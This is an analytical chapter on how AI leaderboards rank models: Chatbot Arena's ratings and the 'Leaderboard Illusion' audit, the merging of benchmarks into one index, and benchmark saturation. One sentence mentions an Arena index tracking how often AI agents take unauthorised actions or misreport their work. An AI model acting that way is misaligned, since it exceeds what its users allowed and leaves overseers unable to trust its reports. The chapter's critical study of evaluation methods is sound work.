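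Visitors may prefer a wrong answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't tell which reply is correct, and will probably choose the more convincing one. The Decoder reports that the engineer Andrej Karpathy became suspicious of the ranking when a Gemini model came first by a wide margin but worked less well for him than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. That is one person's experience, and his requests may have differed from the average visitor's.

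In Task-Dataset-Metric terms, Arena's dataset is the prompts people typed and its metric is the voters' preferences, both of which change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian would have gained points over that period without improving.

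A model's rating can even change because another model leaves the leaderboard, which can't happen on a fixed test like MMLU. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the first kind more common in the first 1,000 votes and the second kind in the next 1,000. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Removing D halfway changed the final ranking, because B kept its early wins and was no longer compared with D when the tasks D did better on became more common. They chose the probabilities to illustrate the effect, so the simulation doesn't show how large it is on the real site.

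### Style and dishonest votes

A long answer with headings and bold type can look more thorough than a short one that is just as good. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for four features: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The correction adds a term for each to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B + \sum_k \beta_k x_k)/400}}$$

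Here *x*ₖ is the difference between the two answers in feature *k*, and *β*ₖ is how many rating points that difference is worth to voters. The program estimates the ratings and the *β*ₖ from the votes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with a rival, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always longer. If the extra length is worth 50 points, the corrected lead is 20.

The correction can remove too much of the advantage of longer answers. Some are longer because they contain more useful information, and the regression can't always separate that from padding. It also corrects only for the features it includes, and the four used in 2024 didn't include flattery or a chatty tone.

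Some votes may be dishonest. According to several studies cited by Singh and colleagues, people who recognise a model from its answers could easily shift its rank with coordinated votes. Arena's defences include bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and a search for suspicious patterns. It is hard for outsiders to check how well these work because the operator removes suspicious votes before publishing data.

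### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. The version Meta had entered was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users could get.

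The entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. The operator also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version as a separate entry. The votes were genuine, but many readers thought they were for the downloadable version.

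### The Leaderboard Illusion

About three weeks later, Singh and colleagues published the most detailed outside audit of the site. It draws on about 2 million comparisons and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the audit after noticing in late 2024 that the site seemed to show one of their models less often than those of larger rivals.

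Their best-known finding is about private testing, in which a provider could enter an unreleased model under a codename, see its rating, and decide whether to release it. To count these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, all from the weeks before Llama 4, and 10 to Google. The site's separate leaderboard for pictures had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from a university. Models sometimes misstate who made them, so the counts are approximate.

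Providers also received very unequal amounts of data:

| Share of all Arena data | Estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Some providers collected more data from the leaderboard than others, partly because visitors saw their models more often. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Private variants collected data too. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A provider that runs its own model also sees every request sent to it, while one whose model runs on somebody else's servers may have to ask the leaderboard's operator, which shared only 20% of the requests.

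Unequal exposure could also affect the ratings themselves. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that found Bradley–Terry ratings accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, worked better when the numbers were uneven.

Singh and colleagues also found that the operator had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88 or 89% of open ones. That difference is modest and may arise partly because weaker models tend to be removed first. The more serious risk is that removals leave groups of models with few opponents in common. In a simulation with seven models, the ranking was correct when every pair could be compared, but four models were out of place when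 only certain pairs could be.

### Training on Arena data

To estimate how much the extra data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model by the same amount but varied the share of training data that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

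| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled (the 112% gain in the paper's abstract), while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, the gain would equal about 200 rating points. Nobody tested whether they do, and a model trained on Arena conversations may have picked up a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

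The gain is plausible partly because visitors often submit the same or similar requests. Of nearly 200,000 requests that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December requests reappeared word for word in January. A provider with many recent requests therefore already has some of the prompts, or close variants of them, that its models will be tested on the next month.

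Training on real requests may well produce a better product for the people who make them, so it is not necessarily cheating. But Arena's visitors are a particular group that includes many software developers. A collection of 33,000 of their conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

### How much private testing can gain

Suppose a provider tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the winner's curse applies just as it does to accuracy scores, and the expected excess is

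$$c_{27} \times SE \approx 2.0 \times 10 = 20 \text{ points}$$

With 20 extra rating points, a model appears to win 52.9% of comparisons with an equally good rival. This advantage is small to a user, but it can move the model up several places where ratings are close.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Near an even match, one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144, and the share of wins in *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Dividing the second by the first gives

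$$SE \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. Singh and colleagues saw errors of about this size when they secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which ended up 38 points apart with nine models in between. The first gap is about one standard error of the difference and the second a little over two, so the second probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

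Their simulation estimated the benefit of 20 private variants at about 50 points, though one summary box in the revised paper still gives 100 points for ten. Luck alone can't easily produce 50 points, because the variants' ratings would need a spread of about 27 points, far more than the sampling error. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from choosing a version that voters actually prefer.

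### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the findings. LMArena has a good case on the size of the selection effect. It simulated identical submissions using real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 that the formula above gives. In a separate note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argues that the critics confused luck with real differences between variants, that helping a provider find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in.

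I find the last two points only partly convincing. Luck affects a model's rating less as it collects more votes, but providers quote the first rating in launch announcements. The variant Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, or even the one the provider releases, as happened with Llama 4.

The operator also says that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't contradict the critics, who used the copies to show how far chance can move a model. On the training experiment, the operator replies that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and no human voters, so the 112% can't be read as a gain on Arena itself. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that Arena data helps with Arena-like requests.

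The dispute over how much of the leaderboard's data goes to open models seems to be mostly a misunderstanding. The operator says the share is 40.9%, not the 8.8% its critics reported. But the critics' figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models brings it to 38.6%.

On preferential treatment, the operator points out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine Cohere models in 2025, including image models. The policy (LMSYS, 2024) describes anonymous tests with private results but doesn't mention testing dozens of variants at once, so a small laboratory could have read it without realising this was possible. The operator says it shows leading models more often to give visitors a better experience.

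### What changed

The operator promised to state openly that providers may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label some ratings provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. The label was for models from providers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules as of April 2026, can be set against what Singh and colleagues had asked for:

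| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Only the provider sees the result |
| Limit variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Show most often the pairs with the most uncertain results | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
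| List every retired model | Public list |

Some of the new rules go further than the promises. Any model that collected votes before its release now has a preliminary rating until enough new votes arrive, however many variants the provider tested. A provider that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. In November 2025 the operator also began to show, beside each model's rank, the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow, as Arena's *Ranking Method* explains.

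The new votes help more if they replace the old ones than if they are added to them. A rating with a standard error of 10 points rests on about 1,200 votes. Adding 2,000 new votes to those reduces an expected excess of 20 points to 7.5, while using only the new votes removes it.

Readers still can't learn how many variants a provider tried, so they can't estimate the excess themselves. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed another remedy, releasing all Arena data to everyone. This would give every provider the same chance to prepare, much as equal practice does on fixed tests, but it would also encourage all of them to train for Arena.

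### Who pays for Arena

In 2024 the project said it was funded only by unconditional gifts. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, and that September it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web reports that the service's annualized revenue was $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

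Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. No source shows that a customer has bought a better rank, and a visible bias would damage the product it sells. But Arena still decides which models to show most often and which to retire, and its largest potential customers have the most to gain from those decisions. It publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the votes it withholds.

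Arena still updates its public leaderboard, and in November 2026 it added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra to the text rankings, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. Arena's *Product Changelog* also records a July 2026 launch of rankings by reward models, which are trained to predict what voters would prefer. In October Arena added an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions or misreport their work. A rank on one of these newer tables doesn't mean that people chose between the models' answers.

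### Voters who disagree

Even with honest votes and equal treatment, one overall ranking may suit few voters. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) examined 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 separate rankings to groups of at least 50 votes, such as those on requests in German or on coding requests in Arabic.

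The overall ranking gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about one vote in ten. About 72% of votes with a winner were offset by an opposite vote on the same two models (the abstract says nearly two-thirds). In groups based on language, the ratings were up to a hundred times as spread out as in the overall ranking, which Moondra and colleagues interpret as much stronger agreement. They then looked for a small set of rankings that together cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability, such as 65%. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21%.

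These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. If 64 voters prefer one model and 36 prefer the other, 72 of the 100 votes cancel out. So a typical lead of 100 points would produce the same figure even if all voters had identical tastes and were just a little unpredictable. Moondra and colleagues also call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable, because a 50-point lead means winning only 53% of the time. They get 53% by using *e* instead of 10 in the formula. On Arena's own scale the figure is 57%, and with enough votes even a small lead can be certain.

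The larger spread within language groups has a similar problem. Ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 ratings, and some groups had barely 50 votes. If a model wins every vote in such a group, the formula raises its rating without limit. Random groups of votes had much smaller spreads, which supports the paper's interpretation if those groups were equally small.

The coverage result is the least convincing. Take any ranking with very large gaps between models, and the same ranking upside down. One or the other will predict every vote correctly, so together they cover everything, whatever the voters thought. Five random rankings with gaps like that would be expected to cover

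$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%$$

of the votes. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. Predicting new votes would be a much better test of whether five groups of voters really exist.

Their basic claim could still be right. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last of the 52 models for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa, and the five leading models moved by an average of 5 to 14 places between language families. Some of that variation is noise from small groups. But models learn from much more text in some languages than in others, so the same one is unlikely to be best in all of them. Arena already has separate rankings for some languages, such as Chinese, which are a better guide for people who write in those languages. Each has wider margins of error, though, because it is based on fewer votes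 than the overall ranking.

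## Combining many benchmarks into one ranking

A different model may lead each of the leaderboards for German, coding and mathematics. But a company that wants to license a single model usually needs one answer, and so does a journalist asking which laboratory is ahead. Operators therefore merge the results of many benchmarks into one ranking, and the merging rule can determine which model comes first.

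### Four rules that can disagree

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 1.67 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 55 | 56.7 | 1.33 |

A has the higher mean score, but B has the better mean rank because it comes first on two of the three benchmarks. B also has the larger share of pairwise wins, which measures how often a model beats another listed model on a benchmark.

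The fourth rule, a weighted index, can favour either. If benchmark 1 has weight *w* and the other two share the rest, A's lead is

$$30w - 5(1-w) = 35w - 5$$

so A wins whenever benchmark 1 gets more than a seventh of the total weight.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call a ranking rule cardinal if it averages scores and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models. BigBench, a large collection of language tasks, is cardinal. When they studied HELM, it was ordinal and ranked models by their share of pairwise wins. If there are no ties, mean rank and share of wins produce the same order, since a model in place *r* among *m* models has beaten *m* − *r* of them.

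### Scores on different scales

Averaging counts a point the same on every benchmark. A's 30-point lead on benchmark 1 therefore outweighs its 5-point deficits on the other two, which is reasonable if all three are about equally hard to improve on. But if developers can easily gain 30 points on the first and need years to gain 5 on the others, A gets the higher mean for the easier achievement.

Even a change that makes a benchmark worse can alter the winner. Suppose benchmark 1 consists of questions with four options, and somebody replaces 70% of the official answers with random ones. Any model matches a random answer a quarter of the time on average, so A's expected score falls from 90 to 44.5 and B's from 60 to 35.5. A still leads on benchmark 1, but B now has the higher overall mean, 48.5 to A's 48.2. Replacing 70% of the answers is extreme, but much less noise would be enough to change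 the winner if the models were closer.

One remedy is to divide each benchmark's scores by the spread among the listed models. Another is to use only ranks. Both make a model's position depend on which other models are in the table.

### How added models reorder the others

Suppose two more models join A and B. C scores 70, 45 and 45, and D scores 75, 40 and 40. Both have a lower mean than A or B, and neither comes first on any benchmark. But both beat B on benchmark 1, where B drops from second to fourth. A now wins 7 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 6, so A takes the lead from B although neither model's scores have changed.

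Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in HELM's results for the MMLU exam questions. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Of the two, only Claude lost a place on speed, and the new overall ranking had GPT-3.5 fourth and Claude fifth. Adding one model caused a reversal like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

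An operator could avoid this by comparing only two models at a time and letting the majority of metrics decide. Then the results may go round in a circle, as they did for three models in formal logic:

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Short output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

On one set of three metrics, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so none of them can be called the best. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics and found cycles like this in 51 subjects.

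The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule based only on rankings can avoid all such problems. Here the models are the candidates, and the benchmarks or metrics are the voters. With at least three candidates, no rule that accepts every possible combination of rankings can do all four of these things: always produce a consistent order, put A above B when every voter does, decide between A and B without regard to other candidates, and prevent any one voter from always deciding the outcome.

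Arrow's theorem doesn't cover mean scores, because they use the size of each lead as well as the order of the models. C and D can't change the order of A and B by mean score. However, the benchmarks' scales have to be comparable.

Gordienko and colleagues point out that real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. For example, if each metric ranks models of a certain size highest and others lower the further they are from that size, majority voting gives a consistent order. Adding a model then can't reverse an existing pair, because each pair is decided separately. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics from HELM for this condition, allowing any ordering of the models, not just by size. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 combinations (41%), so a leaderboard designer has to check whether it holds.

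### Diverse tasks make the ranking less stable

The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery*, by Dehghani and colleagues, drew attention to this in 2021, when researchers mostly compared methods on small suites of tasks. In the example above, leaving out benchmark 1 would put B first under every rule.

Adding more varied tasks might seem to solve the problem, but Zhang and Hardt found that it comes at a cost. They studied seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, including GLUE, MMLU and HELM, and measured two properties of each. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

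$$W = 1 - \frac{12 \sum_{i=1}^{m} (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2 (m^3 - m)}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* the number of models, *R*ᵢ the sum of model *i*'s ranks, and *R̄* the average of those sums. *W* is 0 when every task ranks the models in the same order and close to 1 when the orders are random. Models A to D have rank sums of 5, 6, 9 and 10 on their three benchmarks, so *W* is 0.62.

Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after changes that should not matter. For cardinal benchmarks, the researchers made changes that preserve the order of the models on each task, such as adding random labels. For ordinal benchmarks, they added weaker models. They searched for the changes that would move models the furthest.

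The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, which makes sense because the weighting of tasks can change the overall order only when the tasks disagree. A suite of copies of one task would be perfectly stable but have no diversity, while one with random rankings would be as diverse and as unstable as possible. None of the 18 benchmarks achieved a better trade-off than the straight line between these two extremes.

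Sensitivity measures the worst case, so a high value doesn't mean that a ranking changes every time somebody adds a model. Designers can measure both properties of their own suite with the researchers' software, *BenchBench* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2024).

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs itself. Version 5 came out on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists the leader on each of its nine tests, and the company's methodology page gives their sizes and weights:

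| Test | What it covers | Tasks | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office work across several apps | 657 | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 100 | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 132 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
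| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 70 | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions in many fields | 1,000 | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

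Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get 25% of the weight. Whether that split is neutral depends on how the company drew the categories. In six of the tests, which carry 70% of the weight, the model works as an agent that can use tools. A reader who mainly wants good answers to questions might weight the tests very differently. The weights also reflect a judgement about mistakes. Of the 15% for AA-Omniscience, 10 points are for correct answers and 5 for not making things up. An operator who considered a confident wrong answer worse than no answer could reasonably reverse those numbers.

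Dropping questions can also change how much a benchmark affects the ranking. CritPt has 70 problems, but the index uses only 40, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 on the 40 by 72% to 61%. If both models also solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Removing those problems therefore widens the lead from 6 points to 11, though the benchmark's official weight is still 10%. I think the company was right to drop questions that no longer separate the best models, but this is the kind of rescaling that Zhang and Hardt warn about.

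AA-Briefcase produces a rating like Arena's, which the company converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%. A lead of 100 rating points is then worth 0.75 points on the index, and would be worth twice that if the company divided by 1,000. The company freezes each model's converted rating when it adds the model, so models added later don't change older scores.

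#### How certain is first place?

The launch announcement gives the overall scores without margins of error, but the published results allow a rough estimate. If the errors on the tests are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is

$$SE_{\text{index}} = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \, SE_j^2}$$

Opus 5.5's scores on FrontierCode (46%), Terminal-Bench-Science (59%), CritPt (61%) and HLE-Diamond (68%) contribute up to about 1.3 points to this uncertainty, and those tests have only half the weight. Most of the uncertainty comes from the three tests with 132 tasks or fewer. The company repeats these tests three to five times, but that doesn't reduce the luck in the choice of tasks. A one-point lead is therefore too small to show that Opus 5.5 would beat GPT-6 Astra on other tasks of the same kinds. The 26-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the best models with downloadable weights is far too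 large to be due to chance.

#### What changed from version 4

Version 5 added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, replaced Humanity's Last Exam with the refined HLE-Diamond, and removed three tests, including one on scientific programming. It also dropped questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy. For the first time, most of the index (60%) comes from tests with private questions or answers. This makes contamination less likely, but outsiders can't inspect those questions for faults.

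The change of tests also widened the widely followed gap between the best open-weight model and the leader, from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. That open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, trails Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by at least 18 on FrontierCode. Each of these new tests counts for 15% of the index, so together they account for more than 6 of the 12 points. Private tests may have exposed a weakness that public ones missed, or the new tests may cover work that the leading companies train for more. The index alone isn't enough to tell which. Kimi's overall score of 46 also doesn't show that it leads every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

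Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Claude Opus 5 in first place with 63. By October the top score had dropped to 58, held by the newer Opus 5.5, because the tests had become harder. The company released nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, counting minor ones, and now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

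Frequent revision is hard to avoid when models improve this quickly. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If so, the choice of benchmarks deserves at least as much scrutiny as the way their scores are combined.

### When to use a single number

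If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights, so combining the scores into a single number loses nothing important. A single number also works well for narrowing hundreds of models down to ten, since changing the weights usually won't reverse a difference of 20 or 30 points.

It works badly for choosing among the ten. Sayed and Schuldt warn that an aggregate hides the tasks on which a model is weak, and the leading models tend to be weak on different tasks. A table of separate scores shows these weaknesses. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), on methods for finding the best solution to a problem, uses rankings that can leave two candidates unranked against each other. Such a ranking of the four models above could put A ahead of C and D, which A beats on every benchmark, and leave A and B unranked against each other.

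A buyer who knows what the model is for can go straight to a short list. On FrontierCode, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 42% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%, but with only 132 tasks, that difference could easily be chance. Across the whole index, Terra cost $0.96 per task and Opus cost $10.04, so a software team should probably try both on its own code before paying ten times as much. The list should also include effort settings, because Opus 5.5 at low effort scores only 35 on the index and costs $0.98 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scores 55 and costs $1.27.

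Artificial Analysis offers alternatives to its overall ranking. It has a separate index for coding agents, and its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* links to a tool that recommends models based on how much the user values intelligence, speed and cost. Another tool lets customers build a benchmark from their own work. This takes more effort than reading a leaderboard, but it lets the people who will use the model choose the tasks and weights.

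## What a series of records shows about progress over time

An index that changes its tests several times a year can rank current models but can't show how much better they are than last year's. To measure that, people usually track the record score on a single benchmark. The record is a running maximum, so its curve never falls. The shape of the curve depends on the test as well as the models.

### Jumps, plateaus and ceilings

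The same gain in percentage points removes a larger share of mistakes when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% cuts mistakes by a tenth, while raising it from 90% to 95% halves them. On a chart of accuracy, ImageNet's winning scores look almost flat from 2015 to 2017 (96.4% to 97.8%), but the 2017 winner made over a third fewer mistakes than the 2015 winner.

Whether to count errors removed or correct answers gained depends on the purpose. A company that pays staff to correct a model's mistakes saves half of that work when accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If it instead earns money for each correct answer, any five-point rise in accuracy adds the same five paid answers per hundred.

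The highest score a model can get by answering correctly is often below 100%, because some official answers are wrong. If 4% are wrong, a perfect model scores about 96%, and a rise from 90% to 95% covers five of the six points available. A score of 99% on that test would be a warning sign, because the model would have to match most of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them or by having seen them in training.

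Ott and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for a flat curve: models have reached the test's ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. All three look the same on a chart. Faulty tasks can also flatten the curve, as they probably did on SWE-bench Verified.

Jumps are just as ambiguous, because the table may be missing the records in between. Suppose four papers set records of 80, 82, 84 and 86, but a volunteer enters only the first and last. The table then shows a single jump of six points. This was a risk on Papers with Code, which missed most record-setting papers.

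The curve of records can speed up and then slow down even when models improve at a constant rate. Suppose each year of progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by about 2.7. Starting from 5%, the yearly record would be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The middle years would look like a breakthrough and the last ones like a slowdown.

### What the Papers with Code tables showed

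Ott and colleagues used software to sort 1,079 record curves from vision and language benchmarks by shape. They included only curves with at least five entries over at least a year.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then almost flat | 378 | 35% |
| Almost flat, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The problems in the second group are not necessarily solved, because its curves came close to the highest result so far, which may be well below the highest achievable score. The third group is a reason not to assume that progress on a stalled benchmark has ended. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on individual tasks is hard to predict.

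Researchers also concentrated on a small share of the available datasets. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Leaderboards may attract researchers to a dataset, or people with a promising dataset may be more likely to set up a leaderboard.

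Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here *n* is the number of datasets for a task, *x*ᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average number of uses per dataset. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, which is the value for five datasets used 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times. Concentration rose between 2015 and 2020, though less in language research than elsewhere.

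Koch and colleagues traced 43,140 uses of datasets and found that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of them. Researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks, and only about 7% of papers on generating images tested their models on a dataset made for that purpose. Some concentration is useful, because a comparison needs a shared test and few institutions can afford to build a large one. But a record on a popular benchmark is the best of many attempts, so it tends to rise faster than a record on a rarely used one, even if the underlying methods improve equally. A chart of records on popular benchmarks therefore probably overstates progress elsewhere.

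### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They took most of them from developers' own reports and from widely cited papers, and dropped those without usable leaderboard data. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

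$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}} \qquad\qquad S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right)$$

The index *S* is 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, meaning an *S* of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an *S* of at least 0.9.

The share depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The formula for an ordinary standard error divides by the number of test items, *n*, but this one divides by the square root of *n* so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. On a 500-item test where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, the index is 0.85, which counts as highly saturated. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary version, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them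 stayed in the same one of five bands. The ordinary formula lowers every benchmark's index, so "nearly half" is best read as an upper estimate. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is much better established.

The index also leaves out half of the study's definition of saturation, which requires the top models to score near the ceiling as well as close together. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all scored 10% would count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation and admit that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

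They then looked for properties that predict saturation:

- **Age.** Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all properties together.
- **Size.** Larger test sets were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula. With the same scores of 80% and 75%, the index falls from 0.85 for 500 items to 0.60 for 5,000 and 0.20 for 50,000.
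- **Secrecy.** Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. But the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.
- **Answer format.** Multiple-choice tests and tests with free answers did not differ noticeably.
- **Who wrote the questions.** Benchmarks by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

The age effect may be larger than it looks. Developers tend to stop reporting saturated benchmarks, so the old ones still in the sample are probably those that took unusually long to saturate.

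### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in 14 months. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) reports the best score shortly after the launch. The next two rows come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

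| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
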